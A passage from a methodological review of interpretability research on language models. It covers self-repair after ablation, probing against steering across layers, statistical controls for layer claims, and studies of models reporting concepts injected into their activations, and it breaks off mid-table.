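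Two kinds of change in later layers explain this. When the researchers ablated the attention part of layer 18 on one prompt, the attention part of layer 20 contributed more. Late MLPs, which often lower the preferred token's logit, also lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the model, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some researchers had suspected that models learn such backups from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables units, but DeepMind trained this model without it.

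A small example from the paper shows how an important component can appear to do nothing. Let a component have the value x = u, where u comes from the input, and let the output be

y = x + f(x, u).

In the first version, f = −x, so a later component cancels x's contribution and y is always 0. In the second, f is 0 when x has its normal value and u when x is altered, so y is always u. Setting x to zero has no effect on y in either version, even though x supplies the entire output of the intact network in the second.

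Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single attention heads and ordinary text. They define

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the change in the right token's logit after ablation and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head normally adds 0.5 but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many later heads in several families of models showed some self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Some ablations even improved the prediction. Researchers therefore can't correct an ablation result by assuming that the true effect is a fixed multiple of the measured one.

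Some of the repair involves no component taking over. Before computing the logits, the model rescales the residual stream by its size, a step called LayerNorm. If S and S′ are the sizes before and after ablating a head with no attention or MLP downstream of it, then

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE.

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 to it, and ablation shrinks the stream so that S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, less than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, although they treat this as a rough indication.

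Rushing and Nanda also traced part of the repair to a few neurons that normally oppose a head. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7x in response, ablating the head removes both contributions, and the logit falls by only 0.3x. They think circuit searches can often work despite this problem, because the most important components stand out even when ablation understates their effects. A search is more likely to misclassify components of moderate importance.

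### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu proposed in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026) that most of this apparent compensation is opposition already present in the intact model. They tested four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, on judging statements true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the asserted fact.

Suppose a neuron has the value a on one statement and a′ on its partner. With m as the midpoint and Δ = a′ − a, setting the neuron to v gives a dose of

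λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its value on the partner statement. If a neuron is at 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, setting it to zero is a dose of −3 on the true statement. This pushes the neuron far past its value for "false" instead of removing the signal. On the false statement, the same ablation is a dose of +3, which strengthens the signal it was meant to remove.

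Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose on the neurons that mattered most and measured how much each later direction contributed to the right verdict. They describe the result with a straight line,

E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the dose. A direction with a negative γ is a counterweight, which helps the verdict more as the main signal weakens. One such neuron in Gemma reduced the combined margin for the right verdicts by about 2.1 in the intact model but added about 1.1 when the main neurons had their partner's values. A researcher who ablated the main neurons would see this neuron apparently step in, although its response follows the same line throughout.

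Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. This test detects a slope but doesn't show that the response is a straight line. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the responses at ½ and −½ fairly well, with an R² of 0.65–0.91 depending on the model. A curve predicted them better, though the curvature was small, and the responses levelled off beyond −1. In the IOI circuit of GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach fitted the account. All seven were counterweights, including five of the backup heads.

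The account explains why apparent repair varies so much between prompts, since the strength of an ordinary ablation differs from prompt to prompt. It doesn't rule out the LayerNorm mechanism. Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the changes they checked, but they were swapping values between statements, and they warn that the result doesn't carry over to deletion.

The paper also claims that one neuron in Llama and two in each of the other models carry 53–57% of the verdict. This is how much the combined margin for the right answers fell when those neurons were given the values they take on the partner statement. But swapping the entire statement would reverse the margin, which is a fall of 200%. On the recovery scale used for activation patching, the neurons therefore account for about 26–28% of the difference between a true statement and a false one, which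 is still a large share for one or two neurons.

The selection of directions limits both results. Ahmad and colleagues considered only directions whose output weights promote or suppress words related to truth or falsity, such as "true", "wrong" or "lie". They fixed this list before varying any doses, which protects the test from one kind of bias, but the list would miss a signal spread over directions with no readable vocabulary. The proportion of counterweights therefore applies only to the list, and other neurons may carry as much of the verdict as the ones they found. Ahmad and colleagues also used only statement pairs that the model judged correctly, and read the verdict at a single token.

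### A verified site that did not give control

Hase and colleagues changed facts in a model by editing layers where tracing had not located those facts. *Located but Not Releasable* (Xun, 2026) reports the reverse case, in which a site passed a causal test but did not give adequate control over behaviour.

Xun studied a transformer with only 25.7 million parameters, trained on synthetic problems about cause and effect. In some problems, two quantities rise together although increasing one lowers the other. The model tended to follow the misleading correlation, even though a probe could decode the causal structure from its activations. Xun fixed the success criteria before collecting the data.

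The first test replaced activations at the tokens that described the evidence with activations from a run in which the model was free of the misleading correlation. At the best site, in early-to-middle layers, this produced 89% of the desired change in behaviour. Replacing activations at the evidence tokens also had a clearly larger effect than replacing them at the control sites. Only 48 of 608 problems qualified for this test, so the result describes a selected group.

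The replacement activations came from a run that a working system wouldn't have, so Xun next built a detector to trigger interventions and a steering direction to carry them out. The detector looked safe during calibration, but in the final test it fired in 0 of the 2,400 cases that needed help and in about 7% of those that didn't. Xun at first misread this as a failure of the steering, which had never been applied in the cases that needed it.

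Xun then removed the detector and steered in every case. To measure performance, Xun fitted a line to the model's answers against the true causal effects. A perfect model would have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. The intercept fell from 0.382 to 0.311 at half strength and 0.264 at full strength, still far above the target of 0.08, but the slope got worse, dropping from 0.82 to 0.57. A direction computed separately for each problem did no better than a fixed one.

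Xun concludes that no linear direction at this site would be enough. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because it tested only directions built from differences between average activations, at two strengths, and the intercept was still falling at the higher strength. Transplanting the whole activation at this site from a suitable run had been enough, and that transplant supplied a separate activation for each token. The steering was simpler and used an average over tokens, so it may have left out what mattered.

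### Tests that a location claim should pass

The first check is whether the intervention altered the intended component. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found a natural mistake in existing code for ablating heads in GPT-2 Small. An attention part combines the values zₕ from its heads as

output = Σₕ Wₕzₕ.

To remove head h, a researcher has to set zₕ to zero before the sum. The faulty code instead set a slice of the finished output to zero, which removed a little of every head's contribution. Across all 144 heads, the two methods' effects had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

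The measure of behaviour also has to be able to change. GPT-2 Small got 99.5% of a copying task right and 0% on arithmetic, so its arithmetic accuracy couldn't fall. Huang therefore measured the log probability of the right answer.

Matched controls show whether an effect is specific to the chosen site. Huang picked five heads using half of the copying examples and tested them on the other half. Removing them lowered the log-probability by an average of 0.412 per head, which cuts the probability by about a third. The average was 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets lowered the log-probability as much as the chosen five.

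The same heads also affected arithmetic, by about 0.27. Their extra effect on copying was not clearly larger than chance would produce (p = 0.078), and it was weaker still in a larger rerun (p = 0.274). Huang therefore claims that these heads affect copying more than comparable heads do, but not that they are specific to it. A smaller related model, DistilGPT2, passed the specificity test, so specificity may differ even between closely related models.

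Controls from the same layers are especially important when the chosen heads are in the first layer. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) removed a set of heads from a Pythia model, which lowered accuracy on one task by 38 percentage points. Removing the same number of other heads from the same layers lowered it by 21 points on average, and by 73 points in one draw, because early heads do processing that almost everything else depends on. By contrast, *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) found effects of 12–24% for its chosen heads in four models, and none of 400 random sets had an effect nearly as large.

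Comparing the chosen heads with similar heads is a stricter test than comparing them with random ones. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) matched heads within each layer on six measured features and compared 200 such sets with its chosen copying heads. In a model with 160 million parameters, the chosen set scored 1.092 and the best control set scored 0.056. In another comparison, the chosen set scored 0.319 and the best control set 0.316, and a control set did better than the chosen one on a second measure. The chosen set would probably have looked much more convincing in that comparison if the controls had been random heads.

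A claim that a component doesn't matter needs further checks because other components can compensate when it is ablated, which is called self-repair. Researchers can compare the component's direct effect with the result of ablating it, and ablate suspected backups at the same time. They can also apply the ablation at several strengths to check that it weakened the signal instead of strengthening it.

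None of these controls shows that a site is the only one carrying the signal. To test that, researchers have to change the signal at the site and check whether anything else still carries it. After the neurons in the true/false experiment received their partner's values, the average margin still favoured the right verdict in all four models, so other parts of the network must also have carried the difference between true and false.

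## Whether the signal belongs to particular layers

"The model represents emotion in its middle layers" can mean that information about emotion first appears there, that a probe reads it most accurately there, or that changing the activations there has the largest effect on the output. Each of these can be true of a different layer. In BERT, for example, a probe could still read grammatical number at the noun's position in layers where agreement no longer depended on the information at that position.

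Researchers often start with a probe curve, which plots a probe's accuracy against depth. The curve directly shows only where the signal is easiest to read. Researchers have to compare each layer with the one before it to find where the information first appears, and intervene to find where it affects behaviour.

### The peak of a probe curve and the origin of a signal

The residual stream carries forward whatever a layer writes into it, which makes it harder to distinguish the layer where a signal appears from the layer where it is easiest to read. Suppose layer 5 of a model computes whether a statement is true and writes the answer along a direction d, as +1 for true and −1 for false. Other activity along d acts as noise with a standard deviation of 1. A probe that classifies by sign is then right 84% of the time. Layers 6 to 11 write nothing along d, so the probe does equally well at each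 of them. Layer 12 writes the same answer again, which moves the two classes to +2 and −2 and raises accuracy to 98%, where it stays in later layers.

Sampling error now determines which layer from 12 onwards has the highest measured accuracy. If it is layer 23, a researcher who reports the peak will place the signal 18 layers after the layer that computed it. Accuracy can also fall while the answer is still in the stream. If layer 6 had added enough unrelated activity along d to double the noise variance, accuracy would have dropped from 84% to 76%.

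A partial remedy is to plot the gain from one layer to the next,

gain at layer ℓ = A_ℓ − A_ℓ₋₁,

where A_ℓ is the probe's accuracy at layer ℓ. In the example, the gain is 34 points at layer 5, 14 points at layer 12 and zero everywhere else, so it picks out the two layers that did something.

The remedy is partial because a gain in probe accuracy has several possible causes. The layer may have computed the property, made an existing non-linear encoding linear, or used attention to bring the information from another token. A gain is also the difference between two noisy estimates, so estimating it precisely takes more test data than estimating either accuracy alone. A layer that adds some information but makes the rest harder to decode may show no gain. Conditional probing, with the earlier layer as the baseline, helps detect what such a layer adds.

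### A control that reverses the ranking

Which layer scores higher can depend on the measure. Hewitt and Liang compared the first two layers of ELMo on part-of-speech tagging. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on layer 1 (97.2%) than on layer 2 (96.6%). But its selectivity, which is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on random tags, was higher on layer 2 (31.4) than on layer 1 (26.0).

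The two figures imply that accuracy on the random tags fell from 71.2% at layer 1 to 65.2% at layer 2. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can identify words more easily from layer 1, which helps them memorise real or random tags. Layer 1's higher accuracy on the real task could then come from word identity rather than a better representation of grammar. Layer 2's higher selectivity doesn't prove that it represents grammar better either, because selectivity would also rise if words were just harder to identify from layer 2. Hewitt and Liang leave open which layer represents parts of speech better, which seems right given that accuracy on the real task differs by 0.6 points.

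### Curves with no peak

Probe accuracy sometimes varies too little across layers to support any claim about depth. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, trained classifiers to tell pairs of emotions apart at every layer of two models. In Mistral-7B, average accuracy ranged from about 55% in early layers to a peak of about 89%, so depth clearly mattered. In Gemma-2-9B, it was above 90% at all 42 layers. The paper gives layer 20 as Gemma's peak, but a claim that emotion is located there would rest on a difference of a few percentage points.

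Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, found completely flat curves and also intervened on the models. They studied whether models trained on images use what they learned from images when they reason about space in text. In one task, navigation, the model must decide whether a list of steps and turns leads back to the starting point. In a control task, it must evaluate logical expressions such as "not True and False".

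In Chameleon-7B, a Meta model that handles text and images with one set of tokens, a probe on the full activation distinguished navigation prompts from logic prompts with 100% accuracy at all 32 layers. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to word choice, since the navigation prompts use words like "left" and "forward" while the logic prompts use "True" and "and". The residual stream carries such differences through the whole model.

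They then computed a vision–language direction v, the average embedding of text tokens minus the average embedding of image tokens, and projected it out of the activations. Doing this at layer 5 lowered navigation accuracy from 47.2% to 34.0%, while doing it at layer 20 raised accuracy by only 0.8 points. The probe curve did not show this difference. In a separate scan of single layers, the intervention at layer 5 lowered navigation accuracy by 27.6 points, from 42.0%, and raised accuracy on logic by 5.6 points.

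This is good evidence that the intervention has different effects at different depths, but weaker evidence about spatial reasoning. A navigation question has two possible answers, so guessing would get about half right, and Chameleon scored below that even before the intervention. The lower score may partly reflect answers in an unusable form. The result at layer 20 also doesn't show that the model has stopped using the information by then. Zhang and colleagues found that v accounted for only 0.4 times as much of the variation in the activations at that layer as a random direction did. Removing v there therefore removed very little, and the same information may have been present along another direction.

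The second case is BAGEL, a ByteDance model with separate pathways for interpreting and generating images. In the interpretation pathway, the full probe was at least 99.9% accurate at every layer, much as in Chameleon. But removing that pathway's vision–language direction from layers 21 to 27 hurt performance on the spatial task no more than on the control. Removing 16 directions lowered performance on both, by 19.7 points on the spatial task and 32.3 on the control. Chameleon and BAGEL therefore responded differently to intervention, despite having almost identical probe curves.

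A harder probing task can make accuracy differ more between layers. Zhang and colleagues also trained probes on navigation prompts alone, to predict whether the final position was ahead of the starting point or behind it. Accuracy was 83–90%, compared with 67% for always giving the more common answer. In most of the models, however, accuracy was highest in the earliest layer, which is too early for the model to have followed a long series of instructions. The probe was probably using surface cues, such as how often "forward" occurs. Probes for the distance from the starting point did best in late layers, which is more plausible for something the model has to work out.

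### Reading and steering at different depths

Researchers who want to steer a model often choose the layer where a probe works best. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) tested this practice on three models that accept text, audio and images. The main model was Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which has 28 layers, numbered from 0 to 27.

They probed for five emotions. To find the best layer for reading, they trained probes on audio or image inputs and tested them on text, and the average accuracy peaked at layer 27. To steer, they computed a direction v for joy at each chosen layer and added it during text generation:

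h ← h + 0.12 ‖h‖ v.

The push is therefore always 12% of the activation's length. A separate classifier estimated the probability that the generated text expressed joy. The table shows the average change in that probability over 30 prompts, along with the result for a push of the same size in a random direction.

| Layers steered | Change in joy | 95% interval | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
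| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | +0.549 | +0.393 to +0.693 | −0.098 |
| 18 | +0.152 | −0.004 to +0.313 | −0.067 |
| 27 | +0.021 | −0.078 to +0.128 | +0.019 |

Wang and colleagues report a 26-fold gap between reading and steering (0.549 divided by 0.021), but this ratio compares four layers with one. They argue that position matters more than the number of layers, because layer 18 alone had about seven times the effect of layer 27. Both ratios divide by 0.021, which is indistinguishable from zero, so they could have come out at almost any size. The differences are more stable. Moving from layer 27 to layer 18 adds 0.131, and steering three more layers adds another 0.397, so about three quarters of the gap comes from the extra layers. The interval for layer 18 also just includes zero.

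A larger experiment does support the idea that middle layers are better for steering. Wang and colleagues steered each of the 28 layers alone, with 100 generations per setting. The effect on joy was again largest at layer 18 (+0.194) and was close to zero in the first six layers and the last three. The effects on anger and sadness were largest at layers 17 and 20, though they were only +0.079 and +0.040.

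Layer 27 is also an unusual place to steer because it is the last layer. After it, the model only rescales the stream and uses it to score each token in the vocabulary. Steering there can change the probabilities of the next token, but no later attention head or MLP can process the change. We can therefore infer little from the result about the best layer for reading in a model where that layer is followed by others.

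With all three emotions combined, steering peaked at layer 20, seven layers before the probe. But the probe had already reached 95% of its maximum accuracy by layer 20, so the seven-layer gap comes from the last 5%. Before the experiment, Wang and colleagues had decided that either a gap of at least five layers between the peaks or a correlation below 0.30 between the steering and probe curves would count as a dissociation. The gap was large enough, but the correlation was 0.36 or 0.45, depending on the steering strength, so the curves were moderately similar even though they peaked at different layers.

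In the other two models, the best layers for reading and steering were also more than five layers apart. Phi-4-Multimodal was easiest to read at layer 25 and easiest to steer at layer 15. In MiniCPM-o-4.5 the order was reversed, with reading best at layer 10 and steering best at layer 19. Wang and colleagues conclude that the best layer for steering always falls about half to three quarters of the way through the network. That is a broad range for three models, and steering hardly worked in MiniCPM, where pushing four layers towards joy changed the score by only +0.022, with an interval that included zero. MiniCPM's steering peak therefore deserves little weight.

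They also propose a formula for predicting the best layer for steering:

effect at layer ℓ ∝ max(0, A_ℓ − θ) × max(0, L − ℓ − τ).

Here L is the number of the last layer. The first factor requires the emotion to be readable, and the second requires enough remaining layers for the push to take effect. The idea is sensible and would explain why layer 27 failed. But Wang and colleagues chose the thresholds θ and τ separately for each model, so they had two adjustable numbers for predicting one layer. The formula predicted the exact layer for Qwen but was off by one layer for Phi-4 and by nine for MiniCPM.

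### A case where the rankings agree

Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, made a similar comparison in three speech recognition models, which make more mistakes with some groups of speakers than with others. They probed every layer for the speaker's sex, age and accent. Then they pushed the activations for the group with more errors towards the average for a group with fewer, to see whether the transcriptions improved.

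For sex in Whisper, a layer's probe accuracy was unrelated to the benefit of steering there, with a rank correlation of 0.004. The probe was most accurate at layer 9, while steering worked best at layer 23. For age in HuBERT, the correlation was 0.643, and the probe peaked at layer 13 and steering at layer 12. So a probe can sometimes help identify a good layer for steering, but neither result is a general rule.

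Even the agreement in HuBERT is modest evidence. Steering teenagers' speech towards that of people in their forties at layer 12 lowered the word error rate by only 0.44 percentage points, from 27.6%. The permutation test behind the correlation (p = 0.001) assumes that the layers are interchangeable. But neighbouring layers have similar scores, and two smooth curves can easily correlate even if they are unrelated. The best layer for probing age also depends on the task. It was layer 13 for separating teenagers from people in their forties, and layer 8 for choosing among five age groups.

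The best direction for reading a signal can differ from the best direction for steering with it, even at the same layer. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) kept the layer fixed and varied the direction, from one that separates two classes as cleanly as possible to the plain difference between their means. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering direction was closer to the difference between the means than the best probe direction was in 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer. If a researcher reads with a trained probe and steers with a mean difference, as Wang and colleagues did, part of any mismatch between reading and steering may come from the directions rather than the layers.

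### Signals that change direction between layers

A probe trained at one layer often fails at another, even when both layers contain the information. Suppose that a probe at layer 5 has weights w and threshold b, and that layers 6 to 20 add u to the stream. Applied at layer 20, the probe computes

w·h₂₀ + b = (w·h₅ + b) + w·u.

If w·u is the same for every input, all the scores shift by the same amount and may end up on one side of the threshold. If w·u varies with the input, the order of the scores can also change.

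Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, trained probes on early layers to predict whether a model had judged a logical inference correctly. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the probes' error rate was 0.75% on early layers and 86.1% on late ones. In a Gemma model, it was 3.2% and 86.3%. Guessing would give an error rate of about 50%, so the probes were systematically wrong on late layers.

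Yuan and Vlachos mention a general shift in the activations as a possible cause. At worst, a constant shift would make the probe assign every example to the smaller class, so the error rate could not exceed the larger class's share. Llama judged about 70% of the benchmark correctly, so if the probed examples had the same mix, a constant shift could explain at most 70% errors. Some scores must then have changed order as well. Either way, the error rate doesn't show that the information is missing from late layers. To test that, a researcher has to train a new probe on those layers. The AUROC would also help, because it depends only on the order of the scores, which a constant shift doesn't change.

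The same problem affects steering. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to rate how happy or sad a story was after each sentence, and trained probes to predict the ratings from the activations. They used a probe's weights as a steering direction. When they steered one layer, the probes at the next few layers detected the change, but it soon disappeared and the ratings stayed the same. The change lasted until the output when they steered layers 7 to 14 together.

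Bigelow and colleagues think that later layers corrected the intervention, a form of self-repair. Another possibility is that the change was still in the residual stream, but later probes missed it because they measure happiness along other directions. Subtracting the unsteered activations from the steered ones at each layer could distinguish between these explanations. Steering eight layers also adds a much larger total change than steering one, so its success doesn't show that the signal belongs to all eight. When they steered along the difference between mean activations instead, a single layer was enough. A researcher who had tried only the probe's direction might have concluded that this layer plays no part in the ratings.

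Bourrel and colleagues saw the effect of steering clearly fade in another speech model, Wav2Vec2. When they steered men's speech towards women's at layer 4, the share that the next layer's probe classified as female rose from 8% to almost 100%. By the final layer the share was 41%, compared with 40% without steering, and the error rate rose slightly. In Whisper, the effect of similar steering lasted to the final layer, where the share was 97% instead of 5%, but the error rate fell by only 0.24 points. A change can therefore last to the end of the network and still have little effect on performance.

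Late layers can have the opposite problem, because steering there may act directly on the answer. The Llama model that Yuan and Vlachos studied accepted nearly every inference as valid. Steering at layer 13 of 16 seemed to fix this completely when they applied it only to the kinds of inference the model got wrong. When they applied it to kinds the model had already judged correctly, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model now answered "contradiction" too often. Steering only at the token that gives the verdict had the full effect, and steering only during the written reasoning had none. Steering at layer 13 could change the answer, but this doesn't mean that the model detects contradictions there.

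### A sound test of a layer claim

A fair comparison between layers needs perturbations of equal size, but size can be measured in several ways. Bourrel and colleagues added a vector of fixed length, which is a smaller share of the activation wherever the activations are longer. Wang and colleagues avoided this by scaling the perturbation to the length of the activation. But a perturbation at an early layer passes through more layers than one at a late layer, so perturbations of the same relative size can still cause very different amounts of disruption.

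Sadeghi and Becker match the disruption itself. They measure how much an intervention changes the model's next-token predictions on a set N of neutral sentences:

K = (1/|N|) Σ_x KL(p₀(· | x) ‖ p_T(· | x)),

where p₀ and p_T are the predictions without and with the intervention, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart they are. They compare the effects of all directions at the same K. Used across layers, this rule would allow a stronger push wherever the model tolerates one, which might change the result at Qwen's layer 27.

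The direction should come from the layer under test, since a direction from another depth may no longer carry the signal, as with Chameleon at layer 20. Each layer also needs its own random directions, because some layers are more fragile than others. For ablations, the random directions should remove as much of the activation as the real one. Zhang and colleagues ran this control on the first eight layers of Chameleon. Removing the vision–language direction harmed the spatial task 15.2 points more than the control task. For 20 random directions with matched removals, the difference averaged −1.9 points, and none came close to 15.2.

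Researchers should choose the layer on one set of examples and measure the effect on another, because the best of many noisy results is usually an overestimate. Bourrel and colleagues reran 22 promising settings from their earlier searches, and in nine the interval for the change in errors was entirely below zero. They call these intervals descriptive only, because they had picked the settings after seeing results for them. Fixing the layer beforehand also works. Sadeghi and Becker chose a layer 44% of the way through each model, and its average AUROC for reading was within 0.004 of the best layer's.

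Testing every layer also requires a correction for multiple comparisons. Choi and Weber compared the arrangement of emotions in each layer with human ratings of how pleasant and how intense the emotions are. At p < 0.05, the two matched in 36 of 42 layers in Gemma-2-9B, 17 of 32 in Mistral-7B and 34 of 80 in LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct. Chance alone would produce about two, two and four matches, so the overall finding holds. But the first matching layer, or an isolated one, could easily be a false positive.

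The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of layers, which gives 0.05/80, or about 0.0006, for the largest model. Choi and Weber shuffled the emotion labels 2,000 times, so their smallest possible p-value was about 0.0005, and a layer would pass only if no shuffle matched the human ratings as well as the real labels did. This correction is also stricter than necessary when neighbouring layers are similar. A better one applies each shuffle to all the layers and records the highest score in any of them. To pass, a layer's score with the real labels must exceed 95% of these maxima.

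Finally, the location of the peak needs an interval. Suppose two layers have accuracies of 90.0% and 89.5% on the same 1,000 examples. The first is right and the second wrong on 25 of them, and the reverse is true on 20. The difference is 0.5 points and its standard error is about √45/1,000, or 0.7 points, so we can't tell from the data which layer is better. To get an interval for the peak across all layers, the researcher can resample the test examples with replacement many times, recompute every layer's accuracy each time and record which layer scores highest. If the best layer falls between 14 and 22 in 95% of the samples, the researcher should report that range. Sadeghi and Becker use a simpler rule for their directions and treat all scores within one standard error of the best as a plateau. Under either method, many claims about a single best layer would become claims about a broad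 range of layers.

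## A worked case of models reporting concepts injected into them

If a researcher adds a strong enough vector for "bread" to a language model's activations, the model will talk about bread. Before mentioning bread, some models also seem able to report that someone has altered them. Researchers call this ability introspection. The question here is only whether the report depends on the model's internal state, not whether the model is conscious. Researchers dispute whether the signal behind these reports is real, which components carry it and how much layer depth matters.

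### Concept injection in Claude

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested Anthropic's Claude models by a method called concept injection. To get a direction for a word c, Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about c", recorded the activation h(c) just before the reply, and subtracted the average activation for other words:

v = h(c) − average of h for other words.

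The injection is ordinary steering at a chosen layer with strength α,

h ← h + αv,

at every token from just before the question to the end of the reply. The prompt tells the model that a researcher may inject "thoughts" into it, then asks whether it detects one and what the thought is about.

A second Claude model graded the replies. To succeed, a reply had to be coherent and affirm that there was an injected thought before naming the right concept. Without the required order, a model could write "bread" and then infer from its own text that something was wrong.

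At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injected concept about 20% of the time. The production models never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection, although a true false-positive rate of up to about 3% could also produce that result. Success was highest when the concept was injected about two thirds of the way through the model's layers. Weaker injections often went unreported, and very strong ones produced garbled text.

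Lindsey used the same layer to compute the vector and to inject it, so the peak may show where concepts have the clearest vectors, where later layers respond best to a change, or both. The peak also depends on the task. In another test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey forced Opus 4.1 to say an unrelated word and then asked whether it had meant to. The model usually called the word an accident, but did so less often if Lindsey had injected the word's vector earlier in the conversation. The injection worked best slightly more than halfway through the model and was not effective at the two-thirds layer.

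Lindsey stresses that models usually fail to report the injected concept, that injection puts them in a state that does not occur in training, and that they may make up the vivid details in their replies. The study sets four criteria for introspection: the model's report must be accurate, depend causally on the internal state it describes, not come from the model reading its own output, and derive from an internal representation of that state. The evidence that models meet the fourth criterion is only indirect.

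### Injection might make any "yes" more likely

Without an injection, these models almost always answer "no". A vector that made "yes" more likely in reply to any question would add detections on injection trials without adding false positives on trials that contain no vector. Researchers test for this bias by injecting the same vectors and asking a factual question whose answer is "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

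Lindsey found no increase in "yes" answers to such factual questions in Opus 4.1. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found the opposite in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The strongest injection at layer 0 raised the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no" by 3.19 on the detection question and 3.22 on the factual questions. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999 and differed by 0.01 on average. The yes-or-no test therefore provides no evidence that this model detects injections.

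Before this control, the model had appeared to detect the strongest layer-0 injections with 97.3% accuracy, after Hahami and colleagues corrected for its initial preference of 3.96 logits for "no". A rise of 3.19 logits towards "yes" leaves "no" ahead by 0.77, so without the correction the model would, on average, still have denied detecting anything. Lindsey's test was harder because the model had to say "yes" in its reply. From layer 8 onwards, the shared shift was slightly towards "no" on both kinds of question.

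*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports the same correlation of 0.999 in the same model, with "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" as the control, but takes it as evidence against a yes-bias. The result can't rule out a general yes-bias, because such a bias would produce this correlation.

Larger open models do better on the factual control. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B and found little sign of a general bias toward answering yes. They then asked questions closer to the original prompt. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say so of itself. With the strongest injection at layer 30, it claimed in 29% of cases to feel that it had hands, and in 16.3% of its coherent answers it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts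 into a cow.

These answers reveal a bias that appears only when the prompt is about strange mental events, so questions about breathing underwater would miss it. At layer 30 and some nearby layers, Qwen still reported its own injections more often than it agreed to any of these false claims. This is evidence of detection at those layers, but the raw rate of 53.9% at layer 30 overstates detection there.

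*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), whose authors include Lindsey, tests whether injecting a concept into Google's Gemma3-27B merely biases it toward answering "yes". If injections worked by pushing activations along a single "yes" direction, a vector and its exact opposite could not both trigger detection. But in 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, the vector from one concept to the other and its opposite both triggered detection. A single direction therefore can't be the full explanation, though a non-linear bias could still make "yes" more likely whenever the activations are unusual, whatever the question.

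### Asking where the injection is

A bias toward answering yes can't help a model choose between locations. Hahami and colleagues showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ten numbered sentences, injected a concept at the tokens of one, and began the model's reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. It is located in SENTENCE". They checked which number had the highest logit. They injected the concept into each sentence in turn, so a preference for one position could not raise the score.

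When the injection was at layer 2, the model chose the right sentence up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. For injections at layers 11 to 20, its accuracy was at or below chance. In a second task, the model identified which of two sentences had received the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and again it succeeded only when the injection was at an early layer. Hahami and colleagues conclude that introspection is real but depends on the layer.

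To explain this, they injected a concept at layer 2 into one of five sentences and followed the effects. In layer 3, every head's attention increased most towards the injected sentence. Using the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to activations from earlier layers, they found that the right answer ranked first in 28% of cases at layer 4, 60% by layer 12 and 72% by layer 20. They propose that attention carries the signal to the end of the prompt and later layers turn it into an answer, so a late injection leaves too few layers to complete this process.

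They also argue that late injections fail partly because the network gradually removes the injected change. But a late injection passes through fewer layers before the output, so this process should weaken it less than an early one. The better explanation is that too few layers remain after a late injection. Neither the attention patterns nor the logit lens shows that the model uses these signals, however.

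In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) added a "none" option, so the model had to detect the injection as well as locate it. The table gives averages over six ways of labelling ten token positions.

| Model | Right position after an injection | Right answer ("none") without one |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |

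When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama answered "none" on only 13% of trials without an injection. It is therefore more reliable at locating a concept than at telling whether one was injected. Random vectors of the same length left accuracy below chance in all three models, so the size of the change alone doesn't explain the result. The accuracies were measured under favourable conditions, because Zou and colleagues tuned the layer and strength of the injection and kept the 300 concepts that each model located best.

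### Two thirds of the way through, or the first few layers

The best injection depth varies widely between studies, even when they use the same kind of prompt.

| Study | Model | What counts as success | Best injection layer | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | Detects and names | Not disclosed | About 67% |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma3-27B | Detects and names | 37 of 62 | 60% |
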